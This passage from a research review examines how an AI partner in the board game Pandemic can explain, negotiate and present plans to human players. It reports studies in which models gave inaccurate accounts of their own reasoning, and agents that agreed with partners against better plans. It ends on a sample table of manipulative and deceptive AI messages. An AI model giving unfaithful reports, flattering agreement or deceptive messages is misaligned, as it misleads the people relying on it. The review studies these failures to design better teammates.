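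With all the information combined, 65% became more willing to choose the stronger option and none became less willing. For the weaker option, 57% became less willing and 13% became more willing. These results show that people respond to this kind of evidence, but not that it helps them spot bad advice, because the explanations always favoured the option the program rated higher.

Orner and colleagues also found that such an explanation can mislead. In a smaller game played by language models, they predicted the other players' moves by taking the most likely wording at every step. The predicted outcome was sometimes improbable when the models played with their usual randomness. Pandemic has a simpler version of this problem. If an AI describes only the most likely future, in which Madrid doesn't have an outbreak, it leaves out the one-in-three chance that it will.

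### Leaving out what the partner can work out

Model reconciliation selects the facts that justify a plan. The AI must also decide how many of the plan's steps to mention. *Using Grice's Maxim of Quantity to Select the Content of Plan Descriptions* (R. Michael Young, 1999) describes a method that leaves out steps the listener can fill in. Young's program tests shortened descriptions of a plan on a model of how the listener reasons about plans, and looks for a short one from which that listener could still recover the plan. In an experiment, people who followed the program's instructions made fewer errors and achieved more of their goals than people who followed instructions from other methods.

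The full plan for Atlanta has seven steps, ending with the treatment in Madrid. The message "Give me your blue card in Atlanta so I can cure blue" mentions only two of them, the handover and the cure. The Researcher can work out that she has to travel to Atlanta first and which way to go, since only one route is sensible, but not that the AI wants her to spend her last two actions going to New York, so the message has to mention that if it matters.

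The AI can leave out more when its partner is experienced. An experienced player who hears "cure blue, then Madrid" may work out nearly all of the plan, including the reason for stopping in New York. A beginner given the same instruction may stay in Atlanta instead, and then need her whole next turn to reach Madrid and clear it.

Shortening a message can also mislead, because someone who expects the AI to follow Grice's maxim may assume there is no risk if the AI doesn't mention one. A program that checks only whether the Researcher can reconstruct the steps would leave out the one-in-three chance of an outbreak, since she can carry out the plan without knowing it, even though she needs it to decide whether to agree. Young's method therefore works well for shortening the instructions but poorly for choosing which reasons to give.

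### Choosing a plan that needs less explaining

The AI could also propose a plan its partner already expects. Researchers call a plan explicable if it is close to the best plan in the partner's own model. In the Atlanta position, the explicable choice for the novice is to go to Madrid. She would need no persuading, but the team would get its cure later.

A related idea is legible behaviour, in which an agent's early moves make its goal easy to recognise. For example, an AI on its way to meet a partner could head straight for the meeting place instead of stopping to treat a disease. This helps most when the agent can't speak. An AI that can say "I'm coming to Washington to take your card" loses little by stopping on the way, as long as it still arrives in time.

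*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that trades off explaining its plan against choosing a plan the human expects (explicability). It can choose the best plan and explain it fully, choose the expected plan and explain nothing, or do something in between. It adds the number of facts in the explanation to α times the plan's extra cost, and picks the option with the lowest total. With a higher α, the planner is less likely to choose a worse plan to avoid an explanation.

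Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, measured this trade-off in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander outside has an old map. Rubble may block a route that the map shows as open, or an expected obstacle may be missing. The averages were as follows:

| Plan | Facts in the explanation | Cost of the plan |
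|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the commander expects | 0 | 16 |

The expected plan cost almost three times as much as the best one. On these figures, a robot with α above 0.5 would choose the best plan and explain it, while a robot with α below about 0.13 would choose the plan the commander expects. Not every map had all three kinds of plan, so the averages are only roughly comparable. The ratio also depends on where the researchers put the rubble and does not apply directly to Pandemic.

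People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which made people cautious, and to the effort of checking a plan. A Pandemic player might likewise want to know why the AI proposes the plan she already thinks is best.

Accepting a slightly worse plan can still make sense in Pandemic, because a partner is more likely to carry out a plan she expected. If the simulations show little difference between Atlanta and Madrid, and she expected Madrid, the AI may as well support it. But an AI that always supported the plan its partner expected could never show her a better one.

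### How people explain routes and judge them

In the first of the search-and-rescue paper's two experiments with people, 22 students took the robot's place. Each justified 12 routes to a teammate with a faulty map by marking corrections on that map. Twelve students were asked only to show that each route worked and was the best one, and they usually corrected every error. The other 10 were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked the smallest set of corrections that justified the route. People can therefore give minimal explanations, but may not do so without a reason to be brief.

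The students agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written remarks, and some compared the cost of their route with specific alternatives. This supports combining model reconciliation with a contrastive answer, so the AI could give the missing fact about cures and then compare Atlanta with Madrid.

In the second experiment, 27 people took the commander's place and judged whether the robot's route on each of 12 maps was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for one usually judged the route correctly. They also tended to notice when an explanation proved only that a route would work, without ruling out a better one. Most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

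Chakraborti and colleagues warned participants about unworkable routes but showed them none, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations help people reject a faulty plan. The two sides also differed only over facts about the map, whereas partners in Pandemic often have to weigh gambles and may disagree about how much a danger matters.

### How much to show novices and experts

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it helps to show people how an AI partner makes its decisions. In the computer game Minecraft, the AI collected wood and stone and made tools while the human built a house from 89 pieces. The AI followed simple decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action.

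The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, another showed a short phrase describing what the AI was doing, such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the most detailed showed the whole decision tree with the current path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers paused the game and asked multiple-choice questions. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the AI's decisions, and the tree helped more than the phrase. Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the AI would do next, compared with no explanation. Neither helped them follow the current state of the game, which they could already see on the screen.

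In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house three times, once with each display. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how long each person had taken to build it alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower when they had an explanation.

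Half the participants saw only how the AI chose its own actions, while the other half also saw how it inferred what the human was doing. Experts were faster with less information, but the difference was not significant for novices. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already understood this cooperative partner well enough, so the display mainly distracted them.

Both novices and experts rated the AI with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the AI without an explanation, even though the tree did not make either group faster. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the wrong display for this task.

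Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found a similar gap in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Sixty people each played 50 short rounds with an AI cook, and half of them could see what it intended to do. Those people trusted it more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019). They also pressed fewer keys, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.370).

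These experiments apply only partly to Pandemic. Minecraft and Overcooked keep moving while people read, whereas a Pandemic player can stop and think, so a longer explanation should do less harm. The displays also described only the AI's side of the work, while the Atlanta proposal would have the human accept a risk or give up her own plan. Finally, Paleja and colleagues divided the novices from the experts after collecting the data, which left small groups. The safest lesson is that a beginner and an expert may need different amounts of information, and that a designer should measure both how well they play and what they prefer.

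### When a language model supplies the reasons

A language model can turn any of this material into a fluent message, but it can also produce a plausible reason without it. The reasons a language model gives for its own choices are often incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. Among cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

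*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a clear mismatch between how the model added two numbers and how it described doing so. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better or worse at reporting their reasoning accurately.

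A separate planner creates a more basic difficulty, because the language model did not choose the plan and even an accurate account of its own reasoning would not explain the choice. If the model is given only the board and the planner's moves, it has to guess the reasons for them. It might tell the Researcher that going to Atlanta is the best way to protect Madrid, because that sounds sensible, and she could agree for that reason when the planner actually chose Atlanta for the early cure and accepted a higher risk in Madrid.

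Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* describes an agent that avoids much of this. It does household tasks in a simulated home with partners it has not worked with before. It plans by reasoning logically from written rules, such as the rule that nobody can take an object out of a closed appliance, and uses small decision trees to predict what its partners will do. When someone asks about a decision, the agent builds its answer from these rules and predictions. A language model helps the agent anticipate the next household task but is not the source of the reasons it gives.

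That is harder with the existing Pandemic planners, which rank plans by scores that mean little to a player. But the AI can test a reason before giving it. Suppose the language model drafts "I want your card now because a cure makes Madrid easy to clear". The program can remove that benefit from the simulation, so that clearing three cubes still takes three actions after a cure, and compare the two plans again. If the Madrid plan now scores higher, the benefit was decisive and the sentence is fair. If the Atlanta plan still wins comfortably, the AI chose it mainly for another reason, perhaps because an early cure brings the team closer to winning.

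Such tests need enough simulations to separate a real change from luck. Sometimes no single change will reverse the choice, perhaps because several small advantages together favour Atlanta. The AI can then tell the Researcher that Atlanta did somewhat better overall and how likely an outbreak in Madrid is, so that she can weigh that risk herself.

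## Presenting the plan and taking in the human's reply

After the AI tells the Researcher its plan, she may agree, ask a question, refuse, or suggest something else. If she asks how many blue cards the AI holds, it only has to look up the number. If she refuses, it needs to find out whether something makes the plan impossible or she simply doesn't like it. If she suggests another plan, the AI has to compare that plan with its own. If new cards spoil the plan after the two have agreed on it, the AI has to tell her before she spends a turn on it.

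An interface for joint planning therefore needs a loop in which the AI shows a proposal, receives an answer, revises the plan, and announces any later change. The program has to track the current proposal, the parts each player has accepted, and anything the partner has told it. The Pandemic planners by Sfikas and Liapis and by Sauma Chacón keep no such record, because neither program communicates with its partner.

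Searches found no study since 2021 in which an AI explains a Pandemic plan to human partners. *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (2021) describes a way to share a Hanabi agent's insights with people who watch it play. *Think and Play* (Zhang and MacLellan, 2025) proposes three studies of communication and adaptation in games that people play with AI partners, but reports no results. The closest evidence comes from a maze game, a cooking game and a route-planning puzzle.

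### Text, speech, marks and previews

An AI can present the Atlanta plan in a written message, say it aloud, mark it on the board, or show what the board would look like afterwards. These channels suit different parts of the plan:

| Channel | Conveys well | Conveys poorly | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Reasons, conditions and odds | Routes across the map | Draws the eyes from the board, but the player can read it when she likes |
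| Speech | Warnings and short requests | Long plans, which she has to remember | Hard to miss, but interrupts other talk |
| Marks on the board | Routes and meeting places | Reasons and conditions | Little, since she is already looking there |
| Preview of a later position | What the plan would achieve | Chance, if it shows only one future | Time to compare it with the present board |

In the Atlanta position, a line from Washington to Atlanta and on to New York would show the Researcher her route at a glance. One sentence of text could add what the line leaves out, that she should hand over her card and change course if another city becomes more urgent. A preview could show the board with blue cured and three cubes still in Madrid, which makes the plan's drawback easy to see. But if the chance of an outbreak is one in three, the AI should also show the board after an outbreak and give the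 odds of each outcome.

The undergraduates whom Berland and Lee recorded slid a pawn around the board, without thinking about it, while they described each stop. A digital game could do much the same with a faint copy of the pawn. The maze and cooking studies tested text, speech and marks, but not previews of a whole future position.

### Turning chat into moves in Gnomes at Night

Gnomes at Night is a cooperative board game in which two players sit on opposite sides of an upright maze. Magnets join a gnome on one side to a gnome on the other, so the two move as one piece. Each side has different walls, and each player sees only the walls on her side. She can't move the piece through them, but she can move it through her partner's walls. To reach a treasure, the players have to take turns moving the piece past walls that block the other.

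*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) describes an AI partner built for a computer version of the game, played in a nine-by-nine maze. Each player moved one square per turn, and only one could see the treasure. The players could send each other messages.

Before the program plans a move, a language model, GPT-3.5, replaces each message with one of a few categories, which Chen and colleagues call flags. Five flags stand for moves (right, up, left, down, or stay put), and the others stand for accepting, refusing, asking a question, or sending no message. A search program then simulates possible moves by both players, 100 times per turn, and picks the move it explored most often. It uses the partner's request only to break ties between moves.

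The search also works out which move the agent should request from its partner next, and the program puts that move into a fixed sentence that begins "Can you". If the partner asks for a move that a wall blocks, the agent tells her about the wall. When she asks a question, the language model writes a reply of up to 30 words based on the state of the game.

Flags simplify planning, but they lose much of what people write. One sample message the researchers gave the language model was "Right and then down. First move should be right." The correct flag was "right", which left out the second half of the player's plan. The loss would be worse for a message such as "I'll come to Atlanta if you promise to treat Madrid afterwards", because the flag would leave out the condition, which is the main point.

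The program also assumes that a partner who refuses a move is unable to make it. If it asks her to go left and she declines, it records a wall there and stops considering the move, though she may have declined because she had a better idea. At the end of the games, the program's record of its partner's maze was broadly right but included walls that did not exist. Chen and colleagues suggest that players made mistakes or the language model misread them. In Pandemic, a program that made the same assumption would take the Researcher's "no" to mean that she couldn't reach Atlanta. A separate flag for "possible, but I'd rather not" would prevent this, and the AI could then ask her why.

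To test the language model, the researchers labelled 286 snippets of conversation between human players with one flag each. They used a tenth of the snippets as examples and the rest as a test. GPT-3.5 chose the right flag 74% of the time, and predicted the next move directly with 53% accuracy. Newer models would probably misread fewer messages, but they still couldn't represent a condition for which the program has no flag.

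The main experiment had 150 participants, recruited online. Each played five rounds with another person, with the agent that could talk, or with the same agent without messages. People needed fewer turns with the talking agent than with the silent one (p < 0.05), and did better with it in four of the five rounds. Pairs of people were more efficient still.

The exception was the fifth round, in which a long wall on the human's side cut off the treasure completely. Human pairs did far better there than people paired with either agent. Chen and colleagues suspect that this maze needed a strategy spanning many moves, which players can't arrange by asking for one step at a time. Most joint plans in Pandemic, including the trip to Atlanta, also span many moves.

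The talking agent also sent more messages than its partner, about 18 per round to the partner's 9, and its messages were about twice as long. When two people played together, each sent about seven. The agent made a new request on most turns, whether or not its partner needed one, and it was not designed to weigh a message's value against the effort of reading it.

### Marking several steps ahead

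*Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of the system, which dropped the chat. A player can make several moves before passing control, and both players can see the goal. Each player can also mark a path of any length on the board to show where they would like their partner to take the piece next. The human's marks are large green squares and the agent's are small red ones.

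The agent now learns about its partner's walls from her moves, not her words. For every square and direction, it keeps two numbers, α for evidence that the way is open and β for evidence that it is blocked. Both start at 1, and the agent's belief that the way is open is

α / (α + β)

When the partner leaves a square, the agent adds c⁺ to α for the direction she took and c⁻ to β for each direction she didn't. c⁺ is larger than c⁻ because a player can only move in an open direction, but may ignore an open direction for many reasons. If c⁻ is 0.5, the researchers' formula gives a c⁺ of about 1.77 at the start. After one move, the agent's belief that the direction she took is open rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, and its belief for each of the others falls to 0.4.

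This works well for walls but would be less useful in Pandemic, where the board and its rules are common knowledge. If the Researcher goes to Madrid, her move proves that she could get there, which the AI already knew.

The more useful idea for Pandemic is how the agent weighs its partner's wishes against its own judgement. Its search subtracts 1 point for each step and adds 100 for reaching the goal. It also adds a bonus for landing on squares that the partner has marked. If she marks m squares, the bonus for the i-th is λ^(m−i), where λ is between 0 and 1, so the last square is worth 1 point and earlier ones are worth less.

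The agent follows her marked path only if the detour is small. Suppose λ is 0.9 and she marks a path of four squares. The squares earn about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 point, or 3.44 in total, and the agent loses 4 points for the four steps, for a net loss of 0.56. If a shortcut reaches the last square in two steps, the agent loses 2 points and earns 1, for a net loss of 1, so it follows her path instead. If she had marked six squares to reach the same place, following them would lose about 1.31 points overall, and the agent would take the shortcut.

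Chen and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of programs. They used three mazes with 6,480 combinations of start and goal in each, and played every combination ten times. Agents that searched ahead reached the goal in more than 99% of games, with or without the marks. A simpler agent that tried the shortest path, apart from some random moves, succeeded in 88%. The marks mainly reduced how many steps the agents took and how often they passed control. Looking beyond one step had a small benefit in these mazes. The agents typically took 44.2 steps and passed control 17.1 times when the bonus applied to the whole path, compared with 46.3 steps and 18.0 passes when it applied only to the first square.

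Then 18 university students played three games with each of three agents. One agent took the shortest path, one used its partner's next step to break ties, and the third gave a bonus for the whole marked path. The third agent succeeded in ten more of its 54 games than the shortest-path agent (18.52 percentage points) and three more than the agent that used one step (5.56 points). The students also reported less frustration, less mental effort and more satisfaction with the third agent. The paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons, and a difference of three games is too small to rely on.

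The students' use of the marks is more informative than the scores. Some marked the squares around a closed room to show that they were trapped. The agent interpreted every mark as a request for it to go there, so it would have misunderstood them. Several students liked seeing the agent's intended path, even when it made no obvious difference to the result, but they became frustrated when the agent seemed to ignore theirs. Chen and colleagues suggest adding language so that each side can ask what the other means.

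People using chat could explain an obstacle but planned only one move, while people using marks could show a whole route but not the reason for it. A Pandemic interface needs both chat and marks. The AI could draw the Researcher's route to Atlanta and New York and add a sentence beside it about the card and the risk to Madrid. The human player could answer by dragging the route somewhere else and typing why.

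### Choosing when to speak

An AI that announced every change in its thinking would soon become tiresome. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, met this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their agent's upper layer picks one of twelve small tasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and its lower layer carries it out. The agent can tell its partner the name of the chosen task without any further analysis. But the upper layer chooses again at every moment of the game, and pilot users found the constant updates excessive and confusing.

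The researchers therefore limited the agent to four occasions for speaking:

- The human is standing in the agent's way.
- The agent starts a task that is essential to finishing the dish.
- The agent has travelled a set distance since its last message.
- The agent switches to a new task.

The agent had to wait six seconds after each message before sending another. In the main experiment, 14 people saw each message on the screen for four seconds, 10 heard the same words from a speech synthesiser, and 14 got no messages. Everyone played four 80-second rounds.

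The messages did not significantly improve the scores. People without them averaged 125 points and people with them 114 (p = 0.136). Text and speech produced nearly equal scores, and the groups' ratings of mental effort and of the agent didn't differ significantly. People who heard the messages improved fastest from round to round, by 11.2 points, compared with 8.0 for people who read them and 5.4 for people who got none. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.236). Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a moderate effect. Most participants were experienced with video games, so they may have needed little help.

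Several people in the text group told the researchers that they hadn't noticed the messages until later rounds, a problem nobody in the speech group had. A player who is watching pots and dodging a partner has little time to read and can easily miss text on a busy screen. Speech is probably less necessary in Pandemic, where the game doesn't advance until the player acts.

The agent sometimes switched tasks partway through, after telling its partner what it was doing. People who heard its messages tended to rate it as less trustworthy than the others did (p = 0.100), and Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that these mismatches may partly explain this. If so, an agent that announces a task, such as fetching an onion, and then switches may lose more trust than one that switches without having announced anything.

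The experiment had no group that got constant updates, so it doesn't show how much the four triggers helped. The same approach still applies to a turn-based game, but with different triggers. A Pandemic AI should speak when its partner is about to do something that would break the agreed plan, such as discarding her blue card for a flight. It should also speak when a new card makes the plan worse, or when its own next move will differ from the one it promised. It can leave out changes that don't affect her. For example, the Researcher may not need to know that the AI has decided to treat Chicago instead of Miami after curing blue. A six-second pause would make little difference in a slow game, but a limit of one routine remark per turn would serve the same purpose, as long as the AI could exceed that limit to call off a meeting.

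### Seeing what the other cook intends

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian found that people trusted an AI partner in Overcooked more when they could see what it intended to do, but their scores didn't improve. *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, by Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, reports that experiment and two later ones. In all three, one group saw the AI's current recipe and next actions, while the other group played with the same AI but saw neither.

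In the original experiment, players who saw the AI's intentions pressed fewer keys, and the researchers wondered whether these players were leaving more of the work to the AI or cooperating with it more. In the second experiment, the researchers gave 68 players a way to pass ingredients to the AI. The group that saw its intentions devoted a larger share of its actions to passing (p = 0.003) and trusted the AI more (p = 0.047), but its teams scored significantly worse.

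Berberian and colleagues think the AI's poor play explains this. It was a weak cook, so the more work people handed to it, the fewer dishes the team finished. Seeing its intentions made people more willing to cooperate, but didn't show them that their help was wasted. The Atlanta plan carries the same danger, because a clear display of what the AI will do with the blue card could make the Researcher more willing to give it up, whether or not the AI's plan is good.

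The third experiment measured how responsible and in control its 100 participants felt. In some games, both cooks could reach every ingredient. In others, only the human could reach some of them, so the team could not succeed without her. People who saw the AI's intentions felt more responsible for the outcome in these games. Their sense of control also followed events more closely, rising when a game went well and falling when the two cooks got in each other's way.

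A Pandemic team usually resembles the kitchen with separate ingredients, because each player holds cards that the others need. By analogy, if the AI shows the Researcher how the cure depends on her card, she might feel that the plan is partly hers. None of the three experiments let participants tell the AI that its intention was a mistake, so they cover how an AI presents a plan but not how it takes in the human's reply.

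### Agreeing on a route one step at a time

*Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller, 2025) presents Traveling Adventurers, a game in which people and language models have to negotiate a whole plan. It is based on the classic mathematical problem of finding the best round trip through a set of places. Two players see the same house, with a hallway between every pair of rooms. Each hallway holds coins for both players, but each player sees only her own. They have to agree on a route that visits every room once, returns to the start, and collects the most coins in total. The best route for one player is often not the best for the pair, so they have to exchange information and sometimes give way.

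Like the agent in the 2024 version of Gnomes at Night, the AI here sorts conversation into a few kinds of act. It can suggest, agree, reject, inform or ask. Unlike that agent, it can attach a whole path to a suggestion. Jeknić and colleagues started with the language model GPT-4o alone and added parts one by one. They added a record of the coins that the partner has described, then lists of the rooms that the players have agreed on and those that remain, and finally a program that computes the best route from everything the agent knows. Copies of each version played 100 games with each other on a house of six rooms:

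| Agent | Agreed on a valid route | Found the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 71% | 28% |
| With a record of the partner's coins | 65% | 25% |
| With lists of agreed and remaining rooms | 86% | 17% |
| With a route solver | 98% | 45% |

The lists of rooms helped the agents finish with a valid route but made them less likely to choose the best one. One likely reason is that the agents nearly always agreed on one room at a time. After each agreement, the program fixed that step and planned only the rest. Players can therefore commit to a hallway full of coins that leads to a room from which every remaining route is poor.

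The solver can choose the wrong hallway because it assumes that the partner has no coins in a hallway until she describes it. Suppose the agent sees 6 coins in the first hallway and 4 in the second, while its partner has 5 in the first and 4 in the second. If she has mentioned only the second, the solver values the hallways at 6 and 8 and chooses the second, although the first is worth 11. The agent should ask about the first hallway before suggesting one. The same applies to a Pandemic program that ignores anything players haven't told it, such as the Researcher's intention to collect red cards for another cure.

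The researchers then had people play 50 games with the language model alone and 50 with the version that had a solver. The participants did not know that their partner was an AI. Pairs with the solver found the best route in 10 games, compared with 5 for the language model alone. They scored at least 90, meaning their route was better than about 90% of the possible ones, in 16 games compared with 13. They also finished fewer games (38 compared with 44), mostly because people forgot to submit the route or barely talked to the agent. The solver clearly improved play between copies of the agent, but its benefit with people is less certain.

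The agents were also too agreeable. In games between copies of the same agent, outright rejections made up only 0.1% of all actions. In one case, an agent using only the language model calculated that its partner's suggestion would bring the pair 9 coins at first and its own would bring 11. It still accepted its partner's suggestion because that one suited the partner's own coins better. Jeknić and colleagues attribute this to such models' tendency to please the user. When the agents did reject a suggestion, they usually offered another at the same time. This is good practice because a bare refusal leaves the partner to guess what would be acceptable.

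Some people wanted to go back on a step they had agreed to earlier and described another way to continue from there. The agent could revise a complete route but could not undo a single agreement. A Pandemic program would need to be able to do this, since every draw of cards can change the value of an earlier decision. It should also present the whole plan at once, so that players can judge its drawbacks before agreeing to any part. If the AI first gets the Researcher to come to Atlanta and only then asks for her card, she accepts the trip before she can weigh it against the danger to Madrid.

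### Testing the human's proposal

The AI needs to be flexible enough to use the human's knowledge without being so agreeable that it wastes its own. Yeh and colleagues showed that a language model playing Pandemic can lean towards agreeableness or stubbornness, depending on how its instructions balance social relations against tactics. They also asked the model to explain each choice and counted certain words in its answers. As the instructions gave more weight to tactics, the model used words such as "together" and "coordinate" less often (a rank correlation of −0.83) and mentioned the other player less often (−0.44). It mentioned the city in the threat report more often (0.52).

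The model's stated reasons therefore changed along with its choices, at least in vocabulary. This doesn't show that it weighed the partner's suggestion, because an answer can mention coordination several times without considering whether the suggested city is the right one. The experiment also stopped at the model's answer, so no human partner read or replied to it.

A planner can judge a suggestion by simulating it. Suppose the Researcher rejects the trip to Atlanta and writes, "Come and get the card from me. I'll be in Washington at the end of my turn." The rules let the Researcher pass a card on either player's turn. The AI could move to Washington, take her card, return to Atlanta and cure blue, which uses exactly four actions. The cure would come on the same turn as in the AI's plan.

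The two plans differ in who travels. In the AI's plan, the Researcher spends her whole turn on the handover and the trip to New York, and the AI has three actions left after the cure. In her plan, the AI has no actions left, but she can use all four of hers nearby as long as she ends in Washington. If New York has two cubes, for example, she could go there, remove both and come back. She could still reach Madrid on her following turn and clear it with her third action. Her plan is probably better if the urgent work is around New York, and the AI's if it is near Atlanta.

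To compare the two plans fairly, the program has to keep her turn as she described it, search again for its own best turn, and test both plans on the same shuffles. If it kept its own original turn, it would wait in Atlanta for a card that never came, and her plan would look bad. Sfikas and Liapis saw a version of this problem when their planner changed one player's turn at a time and missed exchanges that required changing both players' turns.

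If the partner's plan does clearly better, the AI should adopt it and tell her why. If its own does clearly better, it can point to the difference, such as a city that had an outbreak more often under her plan. When the results are close, the AI could follow one of two rules used by agents for Gnomes at Night. The 2024 agent used its partner's wish only to break an exact tie, so it could easily seem to ignore her. The 2025 agent gave her wish a small value of its own and accepted a slightly worse path to satisfy it. A Pandemic AI could similarly prefer its partner's plan unless its own raised the estimated chance of winning by more than, say, two percentage points. A designer would have to choose that margin by testing it with people, and could show it to them so that they knew when the AI would defer to them.

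Simulation can't settle every argument. It may underrate a plan that a skilled human would carry out better than the simulated players do. It also can't test a reason that is missing from the model, such as the human partner's wish to try a strategy she has never used, so the program has to ask her about reasons like that.

### Editing the agent and reviewing the game

Sometimes a partner objects to how the agent plays rather than to one plan. Paleja, Munje and colleagues give an example from Overcooked in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. A person put an onion on the counter between the two cooks so that the agent could take it. This plan was better than the agent's and would have saved both of them a lot of walking, but the person had no way to explain it. The agent had not learned to work this way and stood still for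 about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the person gave up and did everything the agent's way, the team scored 40 points.

The researchers then let people change the agent between rounds. Its behaviour came from a decision tree, whose questions led to actions such as fetching an onion or serving soup. People could add or remove questions, choose different actions, and change how likely each action was. In all, 50 people played four rounds in each of two kitchens, in five groups of ten:

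- One group could edit the tree.
- One group saw a new tree after the program had retrained itself on their recent play for five minutes.
- One group could look at the tree but not change it.
- One group played with the same agent without seeing the tree.
- One group played with a neural network, whose reasoning nobody could inspect but which played better from the start.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who edited the tree scored higher than the other three groups whose agents used a tree (p < 0.05), and they improved from round to round. People whose agent used the neural network did about as well as the editors. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other, the neural network did better than every version of the tree, and editing brought no significant improvement.

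People who could see the tree but not change it gained no measurable benefit in either kitchen. A person who learns that the agent will never pick up an onion from the counter can stop putting onions there, but she still can't get it to cooperate. A Pandemic interface that only displays the agent's reasoning may be similarly unhelpful.

Editing is demanding, however. Usability ratings for the editing tool averaged 58 and ranged from below 35 to above 75. In the kitchen with optional cooperation, people who already knew decision trees improved more than the others. Two simple programs that the researchers wrote to share ingredients earned 408 points, far more than any of the groups. Each group had ten people, so the researchers could have missed smaller effects.

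A Pandemic player would find it easier to edit a few rules in ordinary language. She might tell the AI never to leave a city at three cubes for more than one round, or to ask before using a card that she could need for a cure. The planner could apply these rules as limits on its search. If the three-cube rule excludes the Atlanta plan, for example, the AI can tell her that the cure will take a round longer and let her decide whether to keep the rule.

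The best time to discuss the AI's decisions may be after the game, when nobody is waiting for a move. Military and medical teams hold after-action reviews, in which they go over an exercise, look for errors and agree on what to do differently. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu et al., 2025) describes a tool that brings this practice to Minecraft. It plays back the human's and the AI's views side by side and marks the AI's decisions on a timeline. The player can stop at any point and question GPT-4, which answers from a log of events and a description of how the agent works. For example, if she notices that the AI kept chopping wood when she already had enough, she can ask which rule it was following at that moment.

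Gu and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool helps. They propose an experiment in which people build a house with the AI three times, with or without a review after each attempt. They might also introduce faults into the AI's perception, decisions or actions and check whether people can find them. The tool's answers need checking too, because an earlier study they cite found that a language model's explanations of a robot's log files were clear but not consistently accurate.

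A review of the Atlanta plan could use the same division of errors. The AI may have recorded the wrong number of blue cards (perception) or accepted too great a risk in Madrid (decision), or the Researcher may have come to Atlanta and kept her card (execution). In Pandemic, a good plan can also fail because of unlucky draws. A program can distinguish bad luck from these errors by returning to the position where the two players agreed on the plan and simulating several hundred new deals. If Madrid has an outbreak in a third of the simulations, as the AI had told the Researcher, the players were unlucky. If Madrid has an outbreak in two-thirds of them, the AI underestimated the risk, and she has good reason to question its next estimate.

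## Persuading people to follow the plan

Everyone on a Pandemic team wants to win, but the Researcher may understand the Atlanta plan and still go to Madrid. She may think an outbreak is more likely, or would do more damage, than the AI estimates. She may also doubt her own play. If the AI's estimate assumes that both players will use an early cure well, and she expects not to, the safer plan could be better for this team. Some players would rather work out their own turn than follow someone else's plan. Others have seen the AI make a poor move earlier in the game and no longer trust its advice much.

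Each of these reasons calls for a different answer. If a player has misjudged the risk, the AI can tell her the odds of an outbreak. If a player doubts her own play, the AI should simulate the plan again with weaker moves after the cure. A player who wants to choose for herself may prefer two plans with their odds to a single recommendation, and one who has lost confidence in the AI needs claims she can check on the board.

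### Reasons, pressure and deception

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion separately because it takes options away, as a game would if it blocked the Researcher's route to Madrid. They also separate out nudging, which only changes how the options are arranged, for example by offering Atlanta as the default move.

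Suppose the chance of an outbreak in Madrid is one in three. The AI could try to win her over in several ways:

| Approach | What the AI might write |
|---|---|
| Giving reasons | "We'd cure blue a round earlier, but there's a one-in-three chance of an outbreak in Madrid first." |
| Selecting reasons | "We'd cure blue a round earlier." |
| Framing | "Madrid will probably be fine." |
| Pressing | "If you go to Madrid and we lose, it'll be your fault." |
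| Deceiving | "The Madrid card is at the bottom of the deck." |

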